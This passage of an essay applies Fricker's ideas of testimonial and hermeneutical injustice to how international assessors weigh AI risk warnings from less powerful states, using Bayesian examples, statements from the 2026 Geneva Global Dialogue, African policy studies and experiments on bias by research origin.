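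Hermeneutical injustice is harder to apply to a state, because if Wendt is right that a state is not conscious, it has no experience of its own. Wendt notes that even philosophers who defend group minds usually deny that groups are conscious. The sociologist Émile Durkheim, who for a time embraced the idea of a collective consciousness, said that it had no capacity for feeling. Collins's argument is little help here, because people whom the phone system misunderstands have that experience as patients and not in any official role, so it does not belong to the state.

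The population, however, can suffer hermeneutical injustice, and the difficulty may begin in its own ministry. Suppose the system addresses elderly callers in a way that their language reserves for children. They feel belittled and hang up before describing their symptoms. The ministry copied its incident form from a foreign developer, and the form has boxes only for wrong answers and technical faults, so officials log these calls as "incomplete". The minister truthfully reports a high rate of incomplete calls, and the assessors believe it. Nobody has suffered a credibility deficit, but the assessors never learn that the callers felt insulted. This is hermeneutical injustice if people like the callers had no part in choosing the categories.

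A state can still be involved in how such an injustice arises. When the organisers of an international meeting on incident categories leave out its officials, its people bear the effects of that hermeneutical marginalisation. Inviting the officials would help only if they had learned from the callers what went wrong.

Governments themselves also impose concepts on people. Altanian and El Kassar introduce studies of several such cases. Japan rejects the term "sexual slavery" for what its military did to women during the Second World War, and Turkish state institutions promote an account of history that denies the Armenian genocide. Altanian and El Kassar describe both as hermeneutical domination, the philosopher Amandine Catala's term for when a dominant group imposes its own concepts on others.

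### Peoples without a state

If governments can silence people in these ways, treating states as the proper speakers on AI risk may be an injustice. Gentry's *Epistemic Bias* makes a related argument about the ethics of war. The just war tradition allows only a legitimate authority to wage war, and modern writers mostly take that to mean a sovereign state. Gentry argues that states hold identity power in international politics, so other groups lose credibility because they are not states. In the first Chechen war for independence, both sides used terroristic violence, yet Russia seemed far more legitimate because it was a state.

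Gentry calls this a hermeneutical injustice, which stretches the term, because other governments may fully understand a separatist movement and still reject its claim to use force. But the worry about who gets to speak applies equally to peaceful groups and to evidence about technology. Gentry also concedes that a state "does not possess knowledge", and says that politicians, advisers and academics do the judging.

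Suppose a minority in the minister's country speaks a second language with no official status. The AI system fails even more often in that language, but the ministry tested only the national one. This time the assessors believe the minister, and the developer repairs the national-language version. The assessors have given the state a credibility excess, because they took its evidence about one language as evidence about the whole population. The minority is now in a worse position to complain than before the warning, because everyone considers the matter closed.

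An account that rests on group agency would make this worse. Lovett and Riedener expect informal groups to have weaker claims than structured ones. They compare a university with the fans of Japanese animation, who as an agent are "closer to a hummingbird than to a human being". They set aside races and nationalities, which are not organisations. But if epistemic injustice depended on a group's capacity to act, a well-staffed ministry would have a stronger claim than a scattered people whose government had banned their associations.

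Very little has been published on whether a state can suffer epistemic injustice. The studies that Altanian and El Kassar introduce concern peoples, minorities, prisoners and survivors of violence, often with a state as the wrongdoer. Fyfe (2018), in *Testimonial Injustice in International Criminal Law*, finds international criminal courts particularly prone to testimonial injustice, but the speakers there are individual witnesses. In international relations, work on epistemic justice is mostly about neglected thinkers. *Doing Epistemic Justice in International Relations*, for example, recovers the ideas of Andrews and of Amy Ashwood Garvey. *Moral Wrongs, Epistemic Wrongs* (2025) describes epistemic injustice as a failure of recognition, which could connect the concept to Wolf's research on respect between governments.

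On the arguments so far, testimonial injustice applies to international assessment only in a limited form. When prejudice discredits a state's claim, it wrongs the people whose knowledge supports the claim rather than the state, and it also wrongs the delegate if the prejudice extends to them. This holds whether or not the government was elected. Hermeneutical injustice applies only to populations, although other states can cause it by excluding a government's officials from the choice of concepts. A minister who alleges either injustice should therefore be able to say whom the ministry listened to, and assessors should ask whom it left out.

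## When is it prejudice to discount a state's warning about AI, and when is it sound judgement?

Assessors are sometimes right to doubt a health ministry's warning about an imported AI system. The ministry may have tested the system badly, or may want to keep a foreign product out of the country. If the assessors discount the warning for such a reason, the minister may resent it but has no grounds for complaint.

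Fricker considers it obvious that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Prejudice is only one of many reasons they can fail to do so. Receiving too little credibility therefore does not by itself show that a ministry suffered an injustice.

### Honest mistakes and careless ones

Fricker imagines an ethicist who hears an academic criticise a theory in her own speciality. She has looked him up and found him listed under medical sciences, so she takes him for a medic and gives his criticism little weight. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. He has received less credibility than he deserves, but Fricker calls this an innocent error rather than a testimonial injustice, because the hearer did nothing unethical. Fricker admits that this is largely a matter of terminology, and that others may prefer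 to call it a weak form of the injustice.

In a second version, the ethicist makes the same mistake because she searched the web very carelessly. She is now at fault as an inquirer, but Fricker still finds no testimonial injustice, because a stupid mistake does not insult the speaker as a knower.

Assessors could misjudge a warning through innocent error or through carelessness. Suppose an official directory wrongly lists a ministry's testing laboratory as a trade promotion office. Assessors who trust the directory will suspect that the laboratory's warning serves a commercial purpose. Their error is innocent if they had no reason to doubt the directory, but careless if they failed to notice that it was ten years out of date. On Fricker's account, neither error is a testimonial injustice, because neither comes from prejudice.

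Carelessness is harder to excuse when the same speakers always suffer from it. The assessors might telephone laboratories in leading states to resolve doubts, but rely on the old directory for everyone else. Lackey (2018) argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* that hearers are answerable for the evidence they should have as well as the evidence they do have. Otherwise, bigots could justify their beliefs by avoiding everything that contradicts them. Lackey describes someone who refuses to read the work of the women in a department and then underrates them, and calls this normative testimonial injustice. The assessors' low opinion of the laboratory likewise fits everything they know, but they know so little because they did not think the laboratory was worth calling.

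Hearers can also wrong speakers by never considering whether to believe them, as Townsend and Townsend think the Inter-American Court did with the Sarayaku. Lackey's example is a group of male scientists who form no view of their female colleagues' reliability because they never intend to rely on them. Nobody can judge every speaker, and a surgeon removing an appendix need not assess what the nurses say about the weather. But a body that exists to collect evidence about AI risk has little excuse for not reading a ministry's report.

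### Good and bad grounds for doubt

Four facts about a ministry bear on whether its warning is likely to be true:

- **Expertise.** Its staff may or may not know how to test such a system.
- **Access to evidence.** They may have examined the model and its logs, or seen only the advice that patients happened to bring to a clinic.
- **Track record.** Its earlier warnings may have held up or collapsed.
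- **Interest in the answer.** The government may gain if people believe it, for instance because a domestic company sells a rival product.

Each of these can also raise a ministry's credibility. A government that warns against a system it bought and promoted is speaking against its own interest, so assessors should take the warning more seriously.

The minister's race or accent has no bearing on whether the system misreads a phrase that means chest pain. Once the ministry has its own track record, a neighbouring government's dishonesty is irrelevant too. An unfamiliar style of report is a poor reason for doubt if the data are sound.

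National income is a harder case, because poor countries may on average have fewer well-equipped laboratories. Assessors who know nothing else about a ministry may reasonably start from that average. If the ministry then sends its test protocol, data and the names of its engineers, assessors who still reason from the country's income are prejudiced. One way to detect this is to ask whether they would discount a leading state's report as heavily if it came with the same protocol and record.

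### Byskov's five conditions

Even an unfair discount may be too trivial to count as an injustice. Byskov (2020), in *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an “Injustice”?*, proposes five conditions for deciding when it does count, the first two of which come from Fricker:

- **Disadvantage.** The treatment leaves people worse off, either as knowers or socially and economically.
- **Prejudice.** It rests on a prejudice about the speaker.
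- **Stakeholder.** The speaker is affected by the decision in question.
- **Epistemic.** The speaker knows something relevant to that decision.
- **Social justice.** The speaker already suffers from other social injustices.

To meet both the third and fourth conditions, a person must have a stake in the decision and relevant knowledge. Airline passengers have a great stake in how the pilot flies but know nothing useful about it. An accountant may know exactly how a neighbour should fill in a tax return but has no stake in it unless, for example, the neighbour owes the accountant money. Byskov concludes that neither the passengers nor the accountant suffers an epistemic injustice when others ignore their advice.

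Patients and nurses could meet all five conditions when their ministry passes their warning about a phone system to the assessors. They depend on the system, they have seen it fail, and they lose protection if the assessors dismiss the warning out of prejudice. They meet the last condition if they are also poor because of past or present injustice.

Byskov does not require an injustice to meet all five conditions, despite wording each as something that must hold. The more conditions it meets, the greater the injustice, though some conditions matter more than others. In Byskov's view, a graduate of an elite university suffers no injustice if someone once fails to believe him, because he enjoys more credibility than most people in every other setting. By the same reasoning, assessors who distrusted an American laboratory merely because it was American would do it little or no injustice.

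The stakeholder condition seems too strict. If someone ignores the accountant's advice because the accountant is Black, that seems wrong even though the accountant has nothing to gain from the tax return. Similarly, a laboratory may find a fault in a system that nobody in its country uses. The laboratory has no stake in the decision, but assessors who dismiss its finding because of its origin still treat its engineers as unfit to give knowledge.

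### How far should a warning change belief?

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to measure a discount. It requires three numbers. The prior probability is how likely the harm was before anyone reported it. The detection rate is how often the state reports a harm that is real, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reports one that is not. The calculation is:

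belief after a report = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + ((1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI products (20%) cause a certain harm. The state reports the harm for 80% of those products, which gives 160 true reports, and for 20% of the other 800, which gives 160 false ones. Half of the reports are true, so a report should raise the assessors' belief that a product causes the harm from 20% to 50%.

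Now suppose the assessors wrongly assume that the state raises a false alarm 60% of the time. They expect 480 false reports alongside the 160 true ones, so they think a report has only a 25% chance of being true. If they open an inquiry only when harm is at least 40% likely, the wrong assumption prevents an inquiry that the evidence supports. This is a credibility deficit, and it is a testimonial injustice if the assumption comes from prejudice, but an innocent error if it comes from a misprint in an audit.

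In a third case, the state has an interest in raising the alarm, and its false-alarm rate really is 60%. The arithmetic is the same, but 25% is now the correct belief. The size of a discount therefore cannot show whether prejudice caused it. To find out, an investigator would have to ask where the assessors got the 60% figure and whether they would revise it.

Even in this case, assessors should discount the warning rather than discard it. A warning should raise their estimate of the probability of harm whenever the state is more likely to send it if the harm is real than if it is not. Assessors who discard the warning stay at 20%, as if the ministry had told them nothing.

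Assessors may also reach 25% by luck, if they assume a rate of 60% only because of the country's reputation and the assumption happens to be true. On Fricker's definition, the ministry has suffered no testimonial injustice, because it received no less credibility than it deserved. Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, disputes this kind of verdict with the case of Kelly, a Black lawyer with an upper-class accent. A colleague's prejudices against Black people and in favour of the upper class cancel out, so the colleague gives Kelly exactly the credibility that the evidence supports. Luzzi argues that Kelly still suffers testimonial injustice, because prejudice helped to form the judgement. If Luzzi is right, the assessors have wronged the ministry too, although they have lost no evidence.

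### When the discount is fair but its cause is not

The hardest case is a state whose warnings are less reliable because it is denied access to evidence. Suppose the developer gives its model and logs to testers in leading states, but not to this ministry. The ministry sees only the failures that reach its clinics, so it detects 40% of real harms instead of 80%. Its false-alarm rate stays at 20%. Of the 1,000 products, it now reports 80 of the 200 harmful ones and 160 of the 800 harmless ones. A report should therefore raise belief that a product is harmful from 20% to 33%.

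| Case | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Belief after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable state, judged correctly | 80% | 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Reliable state, judged wrongly | 80% | 60% (assumed) | 160 | 480 (assumed) | 25% |
| State with an interest in alarm | 80% | 60% | 160 | 480 | 25% |
| State without access to the model | 40% | 20% | 80 | 160 | 33% |

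Poor access also makes the ministry's silence less reassuring. If a ministry with good access does not report a product, the chance that the product is harmful falls to about 6%, because only 40 of the 680 unreported products are harmful. Without that access, 120 of the 760 unreported products are harmful, so the chance is still about 16%. Assessors who treat silence from such countries as a sign of safety will underestimate the harm there.

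A fair discount can also hide an unfair one. If the assessors know that the ministry lacks access but also wrongly assume a 60% false-alarm rate, they expect 80 true reports and 480 false ones, and their belief falls to 14%. That is below the 20% they started with, so they are treating a warning of harm as evidence of safety. The ministry's lack of access justifies the drop from 50% to 33%, but not the further drop to 14%.

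Philosophers could disagree about whether the accurate discount, which stops at 33%, is a testimonial injustice. On Fricker's definition it is not, because the assessors are not prejudiced and believe the ministry as much as the evidence supports. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, reports that Fricker later distinguished distributive epistemic injustice, which is an unfair distribution of goods such as information, from discriminatory epistemic injustice, which targets people for belonging to a social group. Testimonial injustice is of the second kind. The ministry would then have a distributive complaint against whoever withheld access, not against the people who read its report.

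The case for the other answer starts from how injustice shapes evidence. According to McWilliams, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that a hearer can respond correctly to all the available evidence and still wrong a speaker, if racism or sexism has distorted that evidence and the hearer cannot tell. Endre Begby points out that once a prejudice has become a background belief, it affects how a person rationally assesses anything new. McWilliams takes this to mean that the fault may lie in the society that supplied the belief, not in the individual's feelings. Elizabeth Anderson likewise argues that some credibility deficits have structural causes and need structural remedies. Byskov's sliding scale could support the same answer, since the ministry's people may meet every condition except prejudice, but Byskov also accepts that hearers can have legitimate reasons to discount a speaker.

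Goldberg's argument does not quite fit the ministry. His hearer has misleading evidence about a speaker who knows the truth, whereas these assessors have accurate evidence that the ministry misses more. If they raised their belief to 50% out of fairness, they would misjudge how often such warnings are true. The first answer is therefore better as a judgement of the assessors. It also points to the right remedy, which is to give the ministry access.

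The judgement changes if the assessors helped to cause a ministry's ignorance. They, or the governments that appoint them, may decide who can test models. If they exclude a ministry and then discount its warning because it knows too little, they can't claim that they merely followed the evidence. The reason for the exclusion also matters. A developer might limit access to protect its model from theft, and apply the same rule to everyone. Or it might assume that officials in poor countries leak secrets. If it excludes a ministry on that assumption, the ministry is a victim of prejudice before it has said anything, even if everyone who later reads its report is fair. This is close to what Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which prejudice keeps people from asking someone for their testimony. McWilliams reports that Fricker thinks any purely structural testimonial injustice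 would have to take this form.

Assessors can reduce the discount without giving ministries more access to the model, by seeking confirmation from another ministry. Suppose a second ministry, with equally poor access, independently reports the same fault in the same product. It would confirm 32 of the first ministry's 80 true reports and 32 of its 160 false ones, so an assessor's confidence that the fault is real should rise to 50%. Matching reports from two poorly equipped ministries are as strong evidence as one report from a well-equipped ministry, provided that neither ministry copied the other.

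### Can trusting one speaker too much wrong another?

So far the assessors have heard only from the ministry. In practice, the developer would probably respond, perhaps with support from the government of the leading state that hosts it. The assessors could then judge the ministry correctly and still trust the other side too much.

Fricker denies that a single case of credibility excess is a testimonial injustice. In one of her examples, patients ask an overworked family doctor questions that only a specialist could answer. Their excessive trust burdens him but does not insult him as a knower. Fricker allows that a member of a ruling elite may suffer a cumulative injustice if people flatter him all his life until he is too arrogant to learn anything, but no single moment of flattery is enough to wrong him. She also argues that giving one person too much credibility takes nothing from others,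 because credibility, unlike money and health care, is not generally in limited supply.

These examples concern harm to the person others trust too much. José Medina, in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* (2011), treats excess as an undeserved privilege that contributes to injustice against others. He agrees with Fricker that credibility is not scarce. But according to *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, he argues that judgements of credibility are always comparative, so an excess for one speaker is linked to a deficit for another. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the jurors distrust Tom Robinson partly because they trust the white witnesses.

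Whittaker (2018), in *Adjust Both*, uses invented scores to show why it matters to correct excess credibility as well as a deficit. Suppose Robinson deserves 30 points of credibility and Mayella Ewell's father deserves 10, but a prejudiced juror gives Robinson 20 and the father 35. If the juror follows Fricker's advice and raises Robinson to 30, the father is still ahead and the juror still votes guilty. To reach the right verdict, the juror must also lower the father's score.

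Lackey goes further than Medina and argues that credibility is sometimes scarce. When a suspect confesses to a murder and soon afterwards retracts the confession, believing one statement means rejecting the other. Ordinary disagreement is different. If two people disagree about whether a restaurant is open, one may be mistaken, but both can remain trustworthy. Both situations could arise with AI. If a ministry insists that it handed over its failure logs at a meeting, and the developer insists that no such meeting took place, the assessors can't fully believe both. But if the ministry finds that a system fails in the national language and the developer finds that it passes in English, both can be right.

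The Bayesian example shows how giving a developer too much credibility can cancel a warning that the assessors have judged fairly. After the ministry's report, they correctly put the chance of harm at 50%, with 160 true reports and 160 false ones. The developer then denies the harm. Suppose it would do so in 80% of cases where the product is harmless, and the assessors believe it would do so in only 20% of cases where the product is harmful. They expect 128 true denials and 32 false ones, so their estimate falls back to 20%, where it was before the ministry's report. But if the developer's commercial interest leads it to deny 60% of true reports, there are 96 false denials, and the estimate should be 43%. If the threshold for an inquiry is 40%, the assessors should open one but do not.

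The ministry received all the credibility it deserved. Lackey would still call it distributive testimonial injustice if prejudice led the assessors to give the developer too much, for example because they assumed that companies from leading states do not mislead. This differs from distributive epistemic injustice, which concerns the unfair distribution of information rather than credibility. Overrating the developer breaks Fricker's rule too, since the rule applies to every speaker. She and Lackey disagree over whether this error also wrongs the ministry. Where the two speakers contradict each other, Lackey has the better argument, because the assessors cannot overrate the denial without underrating the chance that the warning is true. Where they do not, Fricker seems right that trusting one too much takes nothing from the other.

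Expertise can produce the same effect. Lackey describes American prosecutions for shaken baby syndrome, in which doctors testified that three symptoms together proved that someone had shaken a child. In 1996 a court relied solely on such testimony to convict Audrey Edmunds, a mother and carer who maintained her innocence, and sentenced her to eighteen years in prison. Research from 2001 onward showed that infection and other illnesses could cause the same symptoms. Lackey objects that one expert's word outweighed all the other evidence, however much there was. The word of a developer's engineers could likewise outweigh a file of reports from rural nurses.

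Still, a developer may deserve more credibility than a ministry. The developer's engineers usually know the system best and can examine parts of it that outsiders cannot. But the developer also has an obvious interest in the system being judged safe, and its host government may share that interest. Assessors should therefore apply all four grounds to leading states and developers too, and discount their reassurances for self-interest as readily as a ministry's alarms.

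Assessors should also check which kinds of evidence they favour. Lackey cites a 2002 experiment in which white participants compared a Black and a white college applicant, one with better school grades and the other with a better test score. The more prejudiced participants gave more weight to whichever measure favoured the white applicant. Assessors who prefer laboratory benchmarks to clinic records may have a good scientific reason, but they should be able to give it without mentioning who produced each kind of evidence.

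Excessive trust within a group can also hurt the group itself. *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice* describes computer simulations of researchers who test two methods, share their results and gradually settle on the one they think is better. All the researchers report with 85% reliability, but members of a dominant group treat one another's reports as more reliable than that. As this excess grows, the whole community settles on the better method less often, because the dominant group overreacts to unlucky early results. When the community does succeed, members of the dominant group tend to become confident of the right answer sooner than everyone else. The model is simple and does not include governments. If states assess AI risk in a similar way, leading states that overrate one another's findings will make everyone's conclusions less accurate, including their own.

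## Are the AI risk claims of less powerful states discounted in practice?

When a government complains that nobody listens to it about AI, it may mean any of four things. Its health ministry may have no delegate present when assessors discuss medical AI. It may have a delegate there whom nobody asks for evidence. The assessors may accept its evidence but change nothing, or they may hear the evidence and not believe it.

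Of the reasons a state may have no influence on a risk assessment, only disbelief is plainly testimonial injustice, and only if it comes from prejudice. A ministry may miss a meeting because it cannot afford the travel. Assessors may fail to ask a ministry for its view because they have no system for asking anyone, though if prejudice is the reason, this is what Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice. Assessors who believe a warning may lack the money or authority to act on it. Any of these can leave patients unprotected, but a state's absence or lack of influence does not show that anyone disbelieved it.

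### What states said in Geneva

Several states made such complaints at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations. The fullest record of the session on safety is the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software.

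Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the session, reported that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said, arguing that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks people measure, which benchmarks they accept, which languages they test and which institutions they trust to certify safety. Her point about trusted institutions is close to a complaint about credibility, but she gave no example of an institution that assessors had wrongly distrusted.

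Pakistan's delegate said that "a small number of states and firms" too often set the standards for trustworthy AI, through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice. The delegate also warned that developing countries will have to accept safety assurances they have no means to check. Bangladesh objected to a few countries writing standards that many must follow, and Brazil asked for developing countries to help write the rules as well as follow them.

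South Africa's position is less clear. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, reports that a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. The South African statement in the transcript is milder. It credits existing frameworks, including those of the OECD and the European Union, with a critical role in establishing a shared baseline, and calls for better coordinated and more inclusive governance. The transcript then jumps abruptly to a warning about inequality, so the transcription software may have missed the passage Orembo describes.

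Most of these complaints concern who writes standards and who has the means to produce evidence. At the session, Bogantes Zamora also cited the UN Scientific Panel's finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. A speaker from an Indian research centre stood in for a colleague, Geetha Raju, who could not get a visa at short notice. But not every absence has such a cause. The chairs called on Austria, Bulgaria, Botswana and Togo, and none of them spoke.

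An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry pointed out that countries have no shared system for reporting AI incidents. Various monitors track failures separately, and nobody is legally required to report to them. Regulators in one country therefore may not learn about failures in another. This affects both rich and poor countries, but rich ones have more ways to work around it.

It is too early to know what effect the complaints will have. The co-chairs took up many of them in their closing remarks, asking for frameworks that the world's majority helps to develop, tests in more languages, shared incident reporting and easier visas. Civil society groups doubt that such remarks lead to action. A joint statement published before the Dialogue by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, criticises international declarations for consistently ignoring and underplaying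 several kinds of AI harm, including discrimination in public services.

Some evidence also suggests that international scientists do believe developing countries. The Group of 77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, told the Dialogue that the UN Scientific Panel's report "confirms, through scientific evidence" many concerns that its members had long raised. The bloc cited the concentration of computing power, data and expertise, and unequal access to AI. These claims are relatively easy to check, since anyone with the data can count models and chips. A ministry's report that a system gives dangerous medical advice is harder to check from abroad, so whether assessors believe it depends more on whether they trust the ministry.

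The Geneva session could hardly test that kind of trust, because the speakers from Pakistan, South Africa, Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia described no particular AI failure at home that others could have disbelieved. The session was about making national rules compatible, and speakers had only a few minutes. Latvia still reported that, while gathering data for a European language model, it had to filter out millions of articles from a disinformation network. It therefore matters why the other five countries gave no such warnings.

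### Do states hold back warnings?

Less powerful states may have expected their claims to be discounted. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), the philosopher Kristie Dotson distinguishes two ways an audience's ignorance can silence people. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows things, so it undervalues or ignores what she says. This is close to Fricker's testimonial injustice. In testimonial smothering, the speaker shortens or withholds her own testimony so that she says only what the audience has shown it can handle.

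Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, sets out the three circumstances in which Dotson thinks smothering typically occurs:

- The testimony is unsafe and risky, meaning that the audience could easily misunderstand it and form false beliefs that do harm.
- The audience has shown the speaker that it cannot understand such testimony, or cannot tell when it has misunderstood.
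- This incompetence comes, or appears to come, from pernicious ignorance, a harmful lack of knowledge that results from the audience's social position.

Dotson's example is domestic violence in African American communities. Some women say nothing about it because they expect outsiders to treat one man's violence as proof of a stereotype about Black people.

A ministry could be in a similar position. Suppose an imported system that ranks emergency patients by urgency has sent home several people who were having heart attacks. The ministry wants to warn other countries, but when it reported an earlier fault, foreign assessors assumed without checking that its nurses had entered the data wrongly. If the assessors assume this again, donors may conclude that the country cannot be trusted with modern equipment. The ministry therefore reports only that "integration is continuing". If the assessors'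 assumption came from ignorance about hospitals in poor countries, the case fits all three of Dotson's circumstances.

The ministry might instead be staying silent to protect a contract with the developer, or to hide that it bought the system without testing it. Neither case would be smothering, because the ministry would stay silent even if the assessors were competent.

Warman reports the objection that it may be too strict to require that the audience has already shown its incompetence, since speakers can reasonably expect incompetence from a hearer's social identity or from prejudices common in the culture. On this looser view, more cases would count as smothering, and the ministry's could be one even without an earlier snub. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, likewise require only a reasonable risk that the audience will misunderstand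 or misapply the testimony. Loosening the condition makes it more important to ask whether the fear is reasonable, because a ministry that wrongly expects contempt from fair-minded assessors deprives them of evidence through no fault of theirs.

No published study appears to show a government withholding an AI warning because it expected disbelief. Such smothering is hard to document because a withheld warning leaves no public record. Researchers could interview health officials in confidence about AI failures they never reported abroad, and why they didn't report them. Research on domestic violence suggests that asking directly may help. Warman cites studies in which most women who had experienced domestic violence would not volunteer this to a doctor, though many would have liked the doctor to ask.

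### Priorities and capacity

Governments may also say little about AI risk because they have other priorities or cannot investigate it. Researchers have examined this most directly in Africa.

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, argue that global debates have not meaningfully included African perspectives, and that African countries therefore have little influence over the rules. They warn that this exclusion could produce safeguards that miss the dangers Africans face, such as the altered audio clips that spread during Kenya's 2022 elections and the deepfakes that worsened ethnic conflict in Ethiopia during the Tigray War. They propose an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual African Union forum on AI safety, along with better public education and protection of human rights.

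Their complaint is mainly about participation and influence, not disbelief. They even sort African risks into the categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which they call the gold standard in the field. They also found severe gaps within Africa, where only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. A government without such activity may have little evidence to offer, even to assessors willing to believe it.

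Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, put more weight on governments' own choices. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements about AI issued by ten African states and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They judged the collection too small and varied to search for patterns with software, so they read each document in full and rated its tone and its emphasis on development and on safety. They also rated how detailed each strategy's plans were.

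All fourteen strategies put a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more, as their ratings show:

| Attention to safety | Strategies and frameworks | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
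| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that attention to safety is uneven and comparatively shallow. It is clearly uneven, but "shallow" needs some qualification, since half of the strategies rate medium-high or high. The word better describes the attention given to what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or advanced systems that pursue goals of their own. Governments wrote much more about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs.

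The ratings also provide a rough check for smothering. If governments held back their worries in public, they would say less about safety in speeches than in their strategies. Of the nine countries rated for both, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda said less in speeches, South Africa said more, and Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Morocco and Zambia had the same rating for both. The four lower ratings for speeches are weak evidence of smothering, because many speeches were meant to attract investment or rally voters, not to inform assessors. Strategies also tend to promise more than governments can deliver, as Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge.

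The study as a whole has other limits. Most African states have no strategy, and those that do are the most active on the continent. Iluobe and Selvan had to leave out some material because of language, and they do not report whether a second reader would have given the same ratings.

Iluobe and Selvan attribute the pattern partly to scarcity, since a government that lacks clinics and electricity may reasonably put AI safety second. The Group of 77 and China similarly called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in Geneva, and the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) uses nearly the same words for the Global South. But Iluobe and Selvan think scarcity doesn't fully explain the pattern, because disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm. They also cite research showing that large technology companies influence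 which issues governments treat as priorities, so a ministry's silence about a company's product may partly reflect that company's influence.

Priorities and capacity can explain why a state doesn't raise AI risks, but not how assessors treat the claims it does make. Orembo argues that international testing focuses on model risk, which comes from a system's capabilities, and neglects deployment risk, which is the harm the system does in a particular society. If she is right, assessors could fully believe a warning from Africa and still have no test that takes account of it.

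### Does the country of origin change how experts judge evidence?

Researchers in medicine have tested disbelief more directly by showing people the same research under different countries' names. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (Skopec, Issa and colleagues, 2020) searched for controlled experiments of this kind and found only three that qualified among 3,501 search results.

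The most relevant study is a 2017 experiment by Harris and colleagues on clinicians in England. Each clinician rated four published research abstracts, on tuberculosis treatment, HIV services, a cholesterol drug and methadone. Four weeks later, they rated the same abstracts again, but the researchers had switched the authors' affiliations between high-income and low-income countries. The high-income affiliations were Harvard and Freiburg, and the low-income ones were universities in Ethiopia and Malawi (Smith 2017, *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*). The clinicians thought the survey was about speed-reading, and only three noticed the switch. Of the 551 who completed the first round, 347 completed both.

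The clinicians rated each abstract from 0 to 100 in three ways. Skopec and colleagues give the average advantage of a high-income source, with the range in which the true figure probably lies:

| Rating | Advantage of a high-income source (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 1.35 | −0.06 to 2.76 |
| Relevance | 4.50 | 3.16 to 5.83 |
| Likelihood of recommending it to a colleague | 3.05 | 1.77 to 4.33 |

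Smith, a former editor of *The BMJ*, describes the drop in relevance and recommendation as around 25%, which is hard to reconcile with gaps of three to five points on a 100-point scale. Some abstracts carried an Oxford affiliation both times as a control, and their ratings did not change.

Of the three ratings, strength is the closest to credibility, and it showed no statistically significant bias. The clinicians apparently believed the Ethiopian and Malawian research about as much as the American and German research, but thought it less useful. In an international assessment, the equivalent would be accepting a state's claims as credible but giving them little influence on the conclusions. The clinicians' lower opinion of the research's usefulness might be reasonable, since a clinician in England may doubt that results from Malawi apply to English patients. The experiment cannot separate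 that doubt from prejudice, because changing the authors' country also changes where readers imagine the study took place.

Smith reports that the researchers attribute the strength result to doctors' well-known criteria for judging evidence, which leave less room for bias. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report told the Geneva session that methods for anticipating, measuring and reducing AI harms are still at an early stage. If the researchers are right, AI assessors may therefore be more prone to bias than doctors.

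Other experiments give mixed results. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes an earlier study in which 899 professors at American schools of public health rated four abstracts. They were more likely to recommend one of the abstracts when it came from a high-income country, but the results for the other three were inconclusive, and ratings of strength again showed no evidence of bias. The paper's own experiment covered a wider range of disciplines and found only weak evidence of bias.

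The study closest to AI took place at a computer science conference in 2017. The organisers split nearly 2,000 reviewers into a group that could see authors' names and a group that could not, and had both groups judge 500 submissions. According to Skopec and colleagues, seeing the names raised the odds of a favourable verdict by a factor of about 1.58 for papers from top universities and 1.01, practically no effect, for American papers. Reviewers seem to have favoured top universities rather than the United States. But the study compared American papers with papers from everywhere else, so it is weak evidence about low-income countries.

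Smith also describes a test of unconscious associations in which 321 health professionals and researchers sorted words and countries as quickly as they could. Four-fifths at least slightly associated rich countries with good research and poor countries with bad research. When asked directly, 58% disagreed that poor countries are as likely as rich ones to produce good research. That answer may accurately reflect average resources, and a quick association does not show how someone would judge a detailed report. These results make prejudice among AI assessors plausible but do not establish it.

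### A test for AI risk claims

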